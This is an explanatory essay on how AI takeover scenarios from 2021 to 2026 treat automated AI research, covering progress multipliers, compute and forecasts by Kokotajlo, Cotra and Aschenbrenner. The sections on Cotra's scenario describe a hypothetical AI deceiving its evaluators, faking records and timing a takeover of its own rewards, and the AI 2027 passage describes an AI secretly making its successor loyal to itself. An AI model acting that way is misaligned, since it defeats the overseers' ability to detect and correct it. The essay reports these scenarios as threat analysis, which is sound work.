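# How AI takeover scenarios from 2021 to 2026 treat the automation of AI research

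## What a takeover scenario has to assume about research automation

An AI takeover scenario is a written account of how humanity could lose control of its future to AI systems, through a sudden seizure of power or the slow replacement of people in the economy, culture and government. Researchers and forecasters have published many of them since 2021, as forecasts, arguments, stories or policy proposals. Most depend on research automation, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

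*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that automating AI research raises the risk of losing control of AI. People who do less of the research understand and control less of it, and faster progress leaves them less time to notice that something has gone wrong. The report is based on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants broadly agreed that extreme outcomes are possible but disagreed widely on how likely they are. One group expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation, and another expected an early plateau. According to the report, new data may not settle the disagreement because each group starts from its own assumptions about how AI research works.

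### Compute and algorithms

AI systems improve through more compute and through algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods and data that get more capability from the same compute. Forecasters often count both in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. If a company trains its next system on ten times the compute, with methods that use it ten times as efficiently, the gain is two OOMs.

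*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company month by month until it builds superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithmic improvements. These include new abilities as well as lower costs, up to paradigm changes such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. Half is a round estimate, and much of the arithmetic below depends on it.

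Research automation affects the algorithmic half first. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, attributes this to faster feedback. A company can use an improved algorithm almost at once to train a better AI, while an improved chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale. The better AI can then look for ways to improve the algorithm further. If this loop keeps accelerating without needing more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

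Compute still matters when AI research is automated, because researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by running experiments, which require chips. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips would have far more ideas than it could test. One of the main disagreements among forecasters is how much this would slow research.

### From coding to research without people

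Technical work at an AI company falls roughly into two jobs, which Toner and colleagues describe by their typical tasks. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Forecasters generally expect automation to start with the engineers' work and then extend to the scientists'.

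Coding is the first part of research to be automated. *AI 2027* calls this milestone the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's more precise definition, the company could use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, later adopted a different milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the automated coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. One way to picture this threshold is a company that would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

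The next stage is running experiments, which includes launching them, monitoring them and stopping them once the outcome is clear. In practice, this stage overlaps with coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland put both stages under "experiment implementation" and expect AI to master them before it masters the choice of experiments. Examples of code are plentiful, and a developer can check quickly whether a program works. Judging whether a research idea was good is much harder, so there is less to train an AI on.

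Even if these two stages were completely automated, other steps would still limit the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if coding became about 100 times faster, algorithmic progress as a whole would go about 5 times faster, though they call this figure a guess. Teams would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to do next. Most of the fivefold gain would come from better use of chips. Because coding would no longer hold projects up, the company could give all its chips to its most urgent team for a while, and the AIs could find bugs before they ruined a costly run.

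Choosing experiments takes research taste, the skill of deciding what to study, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Critics of fast scenarios often invoke Amdahl's law. They argue that if a task takes 10 per cent of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research cannot go more than 10 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that this holds only as long as the experiments stay equally useful. An AI that picked experiments three times as valuable would triple progress even if every experiment took as long to code and run as before. Their arithmetic is correct, but they offer only thin evidence that AI taste can rise far above the human level. The evidence consists of informal answers from eight friends who work or worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median guess was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times faster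 than one staffed by its median researchers.

In the last stage, humans contribute nothing to AI research. A superhuman AI researcher does everything the best human AI researcher does, but faster and in many copies. The AI Futures Project says such a system makes "all human researchers obsolete". Takeoff is the period between AI that automates research and superintelligence.

These stages could arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one, because nobody has a good record of predicting which skills will be hard for machines.

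### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up research with a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks it would take without AI to make the algorithmic progress made in one week with it, using the same computing power. When AI makes the fictional company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, the multiplier is 1.5, because one week of progress would otherwise take 1.5 weeks. The measure includes everything that takes time in research, such as waiting for experiments.

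Kokotajlo and Lifland compare two versions of the leading AI project, one that uses AI freely and one that uses no AI built after 2024 to speed up its research. The second version may still use AI in fixed roles, such as the subject of an experiment or a source of training data. Neither version may add much compute. Because the second version is imaginary, no one can observe it, and every figure for the multiplier is an estimate.

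A progress multiplier is easy to confuse with figures that people can observe. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, worked through an example from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, each researcher's output is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83, times the old level. But research needs compute as well as labour. By a rule of thumb that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, multiplying labour by 2.83 without adding compute speeds up research by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8 times, and only this last figure resembles a progress multiplier.

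Kwa adds that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, which would lower all of these figures, and that colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis. Still, the gap between 8 and 1.8 suggests that comparing authors' speed-up figures can mislead when some measure lines of code and others measure the pace of research.

A multiplier also says less about overall AI progress than it seems to, because it leaves compute out. Take a multiplier of 10, and suppose that half of normal progress comes from algorithms and that compute grows as before. Total progress is then

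0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

times as fast as normal. *AI 2027* rounds this to "about 5x". With a multiplier of 1.5 the same sum gives 1.25, so algorithmic progress that is 50 per cent faster makes AI progress only 25 per cent faster. The assumed half matters a great deal. If algorithms accounted for 30 per cent of normal progress, a multiplier of 10 would yield 3.7 instead of 5.5.

The second complication is that a multiplier measures relative speed, and there may not be much left to discover. *AI 2027* illustrates this with the cost of training a GPT-4-class model (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023). Suppose human researchers had been halving this cost every year, and automation then raised the multiplier to 100. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but not for long. Ordinary research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after, say, another five to ten years,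 and the AIs would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. By then the cost would have halved five to ten times, to between 1/32 and 1/1,024 of its starting level, or 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude lower. A multiplier of 1,000 would take the company to the same point within four days, but no further.

A scenario that predicts an explosion therefore has to make assumptions about both the speed of research and how much room for improvement remains. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the multiplier they use to measure speed would be infinite for discoveries that human researchers would never have made. They say AIs might eventually make such discoveries, and that they do not know how to handle this case.

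### Time horizons and successor models

Forecasts of when automation will begin often start from METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes. The same system has a shorter horizon at 80 per cent, so a figure is of little use without its success rate. According to *AI 2027*, METR found that the horizon on coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

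The AI Futures Project forecasts when coding will be automated by extending this trend and using judgment to estimate how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Its model also accounts for the possibility that compute and staff may grow more slowly, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling may come more easily than the last. METR's tasks test coding far more than research taste, so the trend is better evidence about the first stages of automation than about the later ones.

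A successor model is a new AI system that earlier AI systems have largely designed or trained. It matters for takeover because those earlier systems may decide what it learns. A company that uses AI only to write code still chooses the training methods and tests itself. Once AIs make those choices, a fault in one system's goals can pass into the next, and people may no longer be able to find it.

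The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a company relying on one AI to design the next. Agent-4 is supposed to design Agent-5 to follow the company's written goals and rules, but it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead. After the company finds signs of this plan, the scenario splits into two endings, depending on how people respond. Several participants in the 2025 workshop raised the possibility of an AI shaping its successor this way in general terms, and Toner and colleagues describe it as one of the more speculative risks.

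### The documents and four questions about them

The main documents differ in what they claim to be, and this affects how to read the dates in them.

- August 2021: *What 2026 Looks Like*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, is a forecast in the form of a year-by-year history. It stops at 2026. Kokotajlo later called it "basically entirely intuition-based" in a post for the AI Futures Project.
- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a book-length argument about where current trends lead.
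- January 2025: *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is an argument that people could lose their influence step by step, with no sudden takeover.
- April 2025: *AI 2027* is a forecast. Its authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they were not recommending anything. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the events they describe, though their median estimates were somewhat later.
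- July 2026: the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, which Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up as slowing everything down. Its authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do offer the consequences they describe as predictions of what would follow if governments did.
- Throughout the period: short takeover stories are fiction, and their authors use them to make one possible course of events easy to imagine.

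According to the AI Futures Project's announcement of the 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. 2030 is therefore the date to compare with those in the other documents, because the year in the title is not a forecast of superintelligence.

Four questions make accounts of such different kinds comparable.

1. When does research automation begin? A date means little until it is clear which stage it refers to, since an assistant that writes some of the code may precede an automated coder by years.
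2. How far does it go? AIs might do nearly all the coding while people go on choosing the experiments, or they might take over the whole of research.
3. How much does it speed progress up, and for how long? Some authors give a progress multiplier, others a number of OOMs or of years of progress that fit into one year, and many storytellers give no figure at all.
4. Do AIs build the AI that takes over? The system in question may be one that people trained, or a successor model that they did not design and cannot check. In accounts of gradual disempowerment there may be no single system that takes over.

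## Scenarios of 2021 and 2022: from AI assistants to AI researchers

In August 2021, the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed. ChatGPT would not be released for almost 16 months. Scott Alexander (2025) recalls in *Introducing AI 2027* that, with a lot of effort, a user could get a language model of that time to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to work out where the technology would lead over the next five years.

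He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and wrote the piece for a workshop on stories of this kind. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as settled, wrote 2023 as a continuation of it, and went on year by year. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do.

### Kokotajlo's history of 2022 to 2026

Very little of the story concerns AI that helps build AI. In the story's 2022, AI programming is only a hope: people imagine an assistant with a "web dev" skill that could build a professor's personal website on request. Developers start to combine such skills into what Kokotajlo calls bureaucracies, in which one call to a model hands parts of a task to other calls. These bureaucracies, which people would now call agent frameworks, are not yet very useful.

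In 2023 AI safety researchers begin a big project to automate interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, because examining neurons one by one is tedious and slow. Kokotajlo does not say how the project turns out. In 2024 AI reduces the human talent and time needed to design chips, and he calls the overall effect "small but growing". Chip design is the only case in the published story where AI speeds up a technology that AI depends on.

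In the scenario, the largest models have trillions of parameters by 2025, and researchers have turned from making them bigger to letting them run longer before answering and building better bureaucracies. Human experts still invent the designs and test the variants. When safety researchers ask the AIs for ideas, they mostly get plausible nonsense. One good idea is reported, but it was probably luck. In 2026 AI assistants can handle serious economic tasks, and hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots. People still do the AI research, and world economic growth has not accelerated.

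*What 2026 looks like* gives no progress multiplier or other figure for how much AI speeds up research, but it does estimate ordinary algorithmic progress. In the scenario, training a giant model in 2025 takes a tenth of the compute it took in 2020, and compute costs a tenth as much, so a training run that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. Kokotajlo took these rates from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and made them about 50 per cent faster.

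### Why the history stops

When Kokotajlo published the story, he said he wanted feedback on the first five years before writing the rest. He meant to continue until the story reached a singularity, extinction or utopia. Soon after ChatGPT came out, he explained in a comment under the story that his unfinished draft of 2027 contained an AI takeover and the start of takeoff, with a singularity by 2029 at the latest. He had found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and had wanted to get the finished years online first.

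In his 2025 introduction to *AI 2027*, the sequel to the 2021 post, Alexander says more bluntly that Kokotajlo "chickened out". He adds that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the 2021 post, and that the job limited how freely Kokotajlo could speculate in public.

In the comment, Kokotajlo said he had noticed that people who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away found the story reasonable. He thought they had not looked closely enough at what was happening in it. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need to accelerate AI research, or to take over, that the AIs in 2026, the last published year of the story, did not already have in a weak but fast-improving form.

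The story itself suggests one candidate. Its AIs of 2025 are bad at having research ideas, and nothing in the 2026 chapter shows them improving. Kokotajlo also admits that he "hadn't written much" about takeoff, so he had barely drafted the step, presumably research automation, that would have connected the assistants of 2026 to a takeover a year later. The plot was faster than his own forecast, since his median date for advanced AI at the time was about 2029.

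### Cotra's AI scientist

Cotra wrote *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world by setting off an explosion in science and technology. Her scenario starts with a kind of system that Kokotajlo's story never reaches. A company called Magma trains one model, Alex, to do everything a scientist or engineer can do at a computer, including training other AI models.

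Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. In the longest stage, reinforcement learning, it attempts a wide range of tasks and receives a numerical reward for each result. The tasks include mathematical puzzles, games, software, factual questions and business advice. Some rewards are automatic, such as game scores, but many depend on human evaluators' judgment. Cotra calls the whole approach "human feedback on diverse tasks".

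Magma then deploys Alex, which means connecting it to the internet and putting it to work. It runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies at once, on problems in chip design, biotechnology, materials, energy, robotics, software and AI itself. Their results feed back into the project in three ways:

- Better chips let Magma run more copies on the same budget.
- Profits from any of the work pay for more hardware.
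- AI research makes each copy cheaper to run and more capable.

Only the last of these is a software intelligence explosion. The other two depend on factories and customers, so Cotra's loop is broader than the one in *AI 2027*.

She expects the copies to pack "decades of innovation into months". If that meant 20 years of progress in six months, science would be moving 40 times faster than normal. This figure is not a progress multiplier, because it covers all of science and technology and does not hold the supply of compute fixed. In a footnote she estimates that the technology for a galaxy-scale civilisation would arrive roughly two to five years after deployment, provided nobody deliberately slows progress.

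Cotra supports these speeds partly with a calculation about hardware. About 10 of the leading AI chips of 2021 could match the computation of a human brain, but matching its memory would take about 1,000. A system large enough to store as much information as a brain would therefore have enough computing power to use each of its parameters about 100 times as often as a brain uses each synapse. This is a reason to expect fast thinking, but it does not show that research would go 100 times faster, since the copies would still have to wait for experiments. Cotra does not estimate how much the waiting would slow them down.

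Alex's copies also work on their own successors. Magma keeps training the copies on the results of their research, which may include how well their new models perform. Cotra notes that the copies might first build more powerful and more specialised systems, which would then produce the most advanced technology. But her argument for takeover does not need such systems, because the AI that seizes control can be Alex, which people trained.

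### How Magma loses control

In Cotra's scenario, the problem starts before deployment. She expects Alex to understand that it is a model in training and to know a great deal about the people who score it. Those people make mistakes, and when they do, Alex gets more reward for an answer they believe than for a true one. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward for hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun than for reporting it. Training therefore favours what she calls "playing the training game", looking as honest and safe as possible while deceiving people when that increases reward.

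Magma tests for bad behaviour and penalises any it finds. Cotra thinks this makes Alex behave well wherever the staff can check, but that Alex still benefits from deceiving them elsewhere.

After deployment, automated research weakens human control in two ways. First, people stop understanding the work. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for broad results, such as rising profits or people seeming better off. By then Alex has written almost all of the data centre's code and designed almost all of its hardware, and could show them fake records.

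The second is that a takeover becomes more likely to succeed. Magma can never give Alex the maximum reward all the time, because then nothing would push Alex to improve. If Alex controlled its own rewards, it could have the maximum permanently. As the copies' technology advances beyond what humans have, the chance of a successful takeover rises, until trying has a higher expected reward than continuing to work for Magma. Cotra gives no date for this point and no single event that causes it. If Alex tries too early and fails, Magma penalises the attempt, which teaches Alex to wait for a better chance.

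Alex might not care about reward at all. Cotra thought most other goals would also be easier to pursue without humans in charge, and that a sincere wish to help people was only one of many goals that would have produced the same good behaviour in the lab. Some researchers had told her that training might favour honest models because honesty is a simpler strategy. She was not convinced, but she had no experiment that could settle the question. The evidence in 2022 was mostly harmless cases in which models earned reward in ways their designers had not intended. She acknowledged that worried researchers saw these cases as a warning, while others were reassured by how easily developers had corrected them.

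### What Cotra assumes and what she defends

Cotra claims that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful AI they can. The second is that training with human feedback on diverse tasks, scaled up to larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce an AI that advances science by itself. The third is that companies take only basic and obvious safety measures.

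She calls the second assumption plausible but does not defend it in the essay. She adopts the other two to explore what would happen without special precautions, and says she is not asserting them. She does doubt, though, that companies would stop in time, because she expects at least one developer, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep going and pressure the rest.

Several further simplifications make research automation look more sudden than she expects it to be. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run. The lab is cleanly separated from the outside world, which rules out an escape during training like the one in Gwern's short story from earlier in 2022. One general model does all the research. Most importantly, science is still moving at about its normal pace when Alex starts work.

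Cotra thought a slower course was more likely, in which companies would train and deploy models continuously for years, different models would specialise, and Alex's predecessors would already have automated parts of research. She put the chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years at more than 5 per cent, and thought that the sooner it came, the more its development would resemble her story.

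Cotra does defend the reasoning from the three assumptions to takeover, and the claim that it also applies to slower scenarios. The second claim is harder to accept, because a gradual course would give researchers time to study weaker systems and use them to supervise stronger ones. She calls this possibility the most important potential exception to her argument, but doubts that people would have enough time to make it work.

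### The two accounts side by side

| | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Cotra, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| When does research automation begin? | Not by 2026, apart from help with chip design and a project to automate interpretability; takeoff begins in the unfinished 2027 draft | When Magma deploys Alex; she often pictures the late 2020s |
| How far does it go? | Assistants do economic tasks, while people design the AI systems | Alex can do all the computer-based work of scientists and engineers |
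| How much faster is progress? | No figure | Decades of innovation in months, across science and technology |
| Do AIs build the AI that takes over? | Unknown, because the takeover is in the unpublished draft | Not necessarily: people train Alex, and its copies then improve it |

Kokotajlo's scenario ends before AI does much research, and Cotra's begins with an AI that can already do nearly all of it. Neither describes the stages in between, when AIs write most of the code but people choose the experiments. They also don't consider the slower route of Andrew Critch's "production web" (2021), in which humans gradually lose control of automated companies.

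Cotra, writing 11 months after Kokotajlo, could point to existing models for each part of Alex's training. GPT-3 and its successors had learned by prediction, the game-playing system AlphaStar had learned by imitating people, and other models had learned from human feedback to follow instructions and search the web. She argued that a team with enough money, computing power and human labour could attempt something like Alex straight away. Neither author could know how the public would take to chatbots. Kokotajlo later wrote that he had begun to feel "mildly bad" about building his story around them, until he saw the response to ChatGPT.

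Cotra's account of training was more accurate than Kokotajlo's in one respect. Kokotajlo had expected useful agents to come from models that learned to play games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy. He called this "totally wrong" in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Companies had instead built training environments from mathematics, coding and web research problems, and Cotra had listed the first two among Alex's training tasks. This matters for research automation because coding problems train a model directly in the work of a research engineer.

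### How Kokotajlo's forecasts held up

Jonny Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded 35 predictions Kokotajlo had made for 2022 to 2024. He judged 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong. The share he judged correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. He thought the technical predictions were better than the social ones, and found that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI's abilities.

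Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander, another co-author, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed some exceptions. These judges are friendly to Kokotajlo, but the exceptions they name are much the same as his own. AI propaganda did not transform politics as he had feared, and AI learned to play Diplomacy well in 2022 instead of 2025.

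Two of Kokotajlo's errors matter more for research automation than his overall score. Collier pointed out that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories and how much AI would help with chip design. Kokotajlo agreed, but said his predictions had been too vague to show by how much. AI's help with chip design was the only acceleration of research by AI in the published story, and it was too optimistic.

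The other error went in the opposite direction. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes an estimate by Alexander that algorithmic progress had run at 200 per cent a year, against the 30 per cent in Cotra's forecast. At 200 per cent, efficiency triples every year and grows 243-fold in five years, or about 2.4 OOMs. Kokotajlo had allowed for only one OOM, even after speeding up Cotra's rates. If Alexander's estimate is right, a model of AI progress can be far off even before it accounts for automated researchers.

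Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. The 2021 story had followed AI from predicting text to acting as an agent, and he had placed those changes in roughly the right years. *AI 2027* extended less far into the future but covered more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion, and he expected these changes to be harder to predict.

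## Situational Awareness: a decade of progress in a year

Cotra's AI scientists achieved decades of innovation in months, but she did not estimate how much time they would lose waiting for experiments. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, tried to account for this delay and still expected AI researchers to make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI treated as a leak. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, and launched an investment fund for advanced AI at the same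 time. He therefore had a financial interest in the subject as well as an insider's knowledge of it.

### The trend to 2027

Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute", which adds the OOMs gained from more compute to those gained from better algorithms. He puts both trends at about 0.5 OOMs a year. The rate for compute comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best data on algorithms come from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given score fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models up to 2023, with more uncertainty, partly because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods.

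In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he measures progress against the four-year step from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023). He estimates that step at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute and compares it to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. The two trend rates alone would give 4, so reaching 5 would take something extra, such as a computing cluster costing over $100 billion, which he considers plausible but less certain than one costing tens of billions.

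"Situational Awareness" adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. On a set of METR's tasks, for example, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5 per cent of the time. The version OpenAI released reached 20 per cent, and further training, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40 per cent.

He thought the largest remaining obstacle was that models could not work on anything for long. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. He believed fairly little extra training might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes over such periods, which would turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote employees.

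He concludes from these trends that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He calls such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is close to what the AI Futures Project calls a superhuman AI researcher, because he expects enormous numbers of copies to run at once and soon to work much faster than people.

The trend lines support only part of this conclusion. They show how much effective compute might grow, but not how much an AI researcher's job requires. Aschenbrenner relies on the comparison with schoolchildren for that step, and he calls the comparison highly imperfect.

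He also warns that progress could stall for lack of data. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web contained only about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. He expects companies to find a way around the shortage, partly because people learn a great deal from one textbook and partly because insiders are optimistic. He thinks that if the rapid growth of the 2020s does not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off, because spending and chip performance cannot keep rising so fast.

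### A hundred million researchers

Aschenbrenner next asks how many AI researchers a company could run in 2027. He assumes tens of millions of A100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or their equivalent in newer chips. He prices an hour on one of them at $1 and takes OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo, about 33,000 tokens per dollar. With 30 million chips, the sum is

30 million × $1 × 33,000 ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour.

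If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, chips generating a trillion tokens an hour match the thinking of about 170 million people. "Situational Awareness" rounds this up to 200 million and reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents" working day and night.

The calculation assumes that an AI needs as many tokens as a person to reach the same insight. If it needed ten times as many, the count would fall to 10 million. The calculation also assumes that much more capable models will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Aschenbrenner defends this by pointing out that GPT-4 had become cheaper than GPT-3 was at its release. He says the exact number does not matter much, and this is fair. A leading company had a few hundred researchers and engineers, so even one million AI researchers would multiply the workforce several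 thousand times.

Aschenbrenner then argues that the AI researchers could be made faster, for example by running fewer copies at higher speed. By an estimate he takes from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. If the copies start at 5 times human speed and k is 5, each group of 125 becomes one copy working at about 125 times human speed. Aschenbrenner gets about a million such copies from his 100 million. He seems to count some of the speed twice, because his 100 million were equivalents of people thinking at normal speed. At five times human speed, 20 million copies would produce the same output, and replacing each group of 125 with one faster copy would leave about 160,000.

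The other method is to have the AI researchers look for a more efficient model first. A year after GPT-4's release, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had similar scores on reasoning tests and ran about ten times as fast as the original version of GPT-4. Aschenbrenner argues that if a few hundred people could achieve this in a year, automated researchers could soon do the same or better. He therefore expects 100 million automated researchers "not long after" automation begins, each working at 100 times human speed and finishing a year of work in under four days.

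He expects them to have other advantages over people. They could read every paper on machine learning and learn from every experiment their company had ever run. The company could also train one of them in its methods and then copy it, whereas 100 million new employees would each need training.

### From a millionfold workforce to a tenfold speed-up

All this would increase research effort about a millionfold, yet Aschenbrenner claims only a tenfold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. He thinks the shortage of compute for experiments would account for most of the difference. At the human rate of 0.5 OOMs a year, 5 OOMs of progress would take ten years. Making that progress in one year would mean an average progress multiplier of 10, and making it in six months would mean 20. Since he expects progress to accelerate, the multiplier would be lower at the start of the year and higher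 towards the end.

Another reason ten is a minimum is that Aschenbrenner expects human research to slow down in the 2030s, once most of the easy discoveries are gone and companies have already hired much of the available talent. Without AI, 5 OOMs would take more than ten years, so achieving them in one year would mean a multiplier above 10. But the AI researchers would face the same shortage of easy discoveries, which would make the 5 OOMs harder for them to reach too.

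Compute would add about 0.5 OOMs in the same year, for a total of 5.5 instead of the usual 1. Overall AI progress would be 5.5 times as fast as normal, as it would be with a multiplier of 10 under *AI 2027*'s assumptions. Aschenbrenner compares the algorithmic gain to another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from an AI as good as the best researchers.

In his fastest version AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. The chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* also describes a softer course:

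| Period | What AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Nearly replaces engineers, with blind spots in other work | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 2027/28 | Automates more than 90 per cent of research | 3 times or more |
| 2028/29 | Automates all of it, leading to superintelligence | 10 times or more |

The course of events in "Situational Awareness" includes the intermediate stages missing from Kokotajlo's story and Cotra's scenario. People still do part of the research for most of it.

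### Waiting for experiments

Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of compute for experiments the most important obstacle, but he argues that AI researchers could get at least ten times as much out of each experiment as people do.

"Situational Awareness" points out that much research needs only small experiments. Training the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, took a few days on eight chips. By 2027 "small" could mean as large as GPT-4, and a company could train 100,000 models of that size in a year. Every gain in efficiency would also reduce the computing power needed for the next experiments. With 100 million automated researchers, though, this comes to one GPT-4-sized experiment per thousand researchers per year. Almost all of them would have to contribute through thought, code or much smaller tests.

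Automated researchers could make better use of each experiment. A thousand of them could check the code for a month before it ran. Colleagues at AI companies told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs, getting things right the first time and running only informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. He also expects AI to predict many results without running the experiment. An intern had told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because he already knew how they would come out.

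These are plausible ways to save compute, but the evidence for a factor of ten is informal. The colleagues' upper estimate reaches ten, but their lower one falls well short, and better intuition would then have to make up the difference. Aschenbrenner's main argument is that he finds it "hard to believe" that so many brilliant researchers could not manage a tenfold improvement. By the rule of thumb Kwa applied to Anthropic's coding figures, a tenfold speed-up would need only about 66 times as much labour. However, that rule assumes that extra labour never stops helping, which sceptics dispute.

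The best counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, while perhaps a thousand people at the leading companies produce most of the important algorithmic progress. If labour were the main constraint, the academics should contribute more, so Bradbury concluded that they lack compute.

Aschenbrenner answers that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable in quality, that most of them had worked on the wrong problems, and that they do not know the companies' unpublished methods. These are good reasons to expect less from academics than their numbers suggest, but a shortage of compute could also have limited their progress. As a counterexample, he says that Google DeepMind was not clearly ahead of OpenAI, although it reportedly had far more compute for experiments. This is weak evidence, because he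 presents the difference in compute as a rumour.

Large training runs cause a separate delay, because each takes months. *Situational Awareness* suggests doing only one or two during the intelligence explosion, each using several orders of magnitude of gains from new discoveries. Alternatively, a company could give up one of its five orders of magnitude of gains to finish a run in days.

### Tasks that resist automation

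By Amdahl's law, automating 70 per cent of research could make it at most about 3.3 times faster. Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning, so his more gradual scenario has only a threefold speed-up while people still do some of the work. He agrees with economists that a few hard-to-automate tasks can hold back a whole economy, but he thinks this limit would not last long in AI research, because AI research is a single job that people do entirely on computers. He expects the last parts of the work to delay full automation by a couple of years.

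To show that AI could do AI research, Aschenbrenner lists important discoveries that look simple. One amounted to adding a layer's input to its output, and another to correcting a mistake in earlier work on how big models should be. But an idea that is easy to describe can still be hard to pick out from thousands of equally simple ideas that fail. His examples are better evidence that AI could implement a breakthrough than that it would have the research taste to find one.

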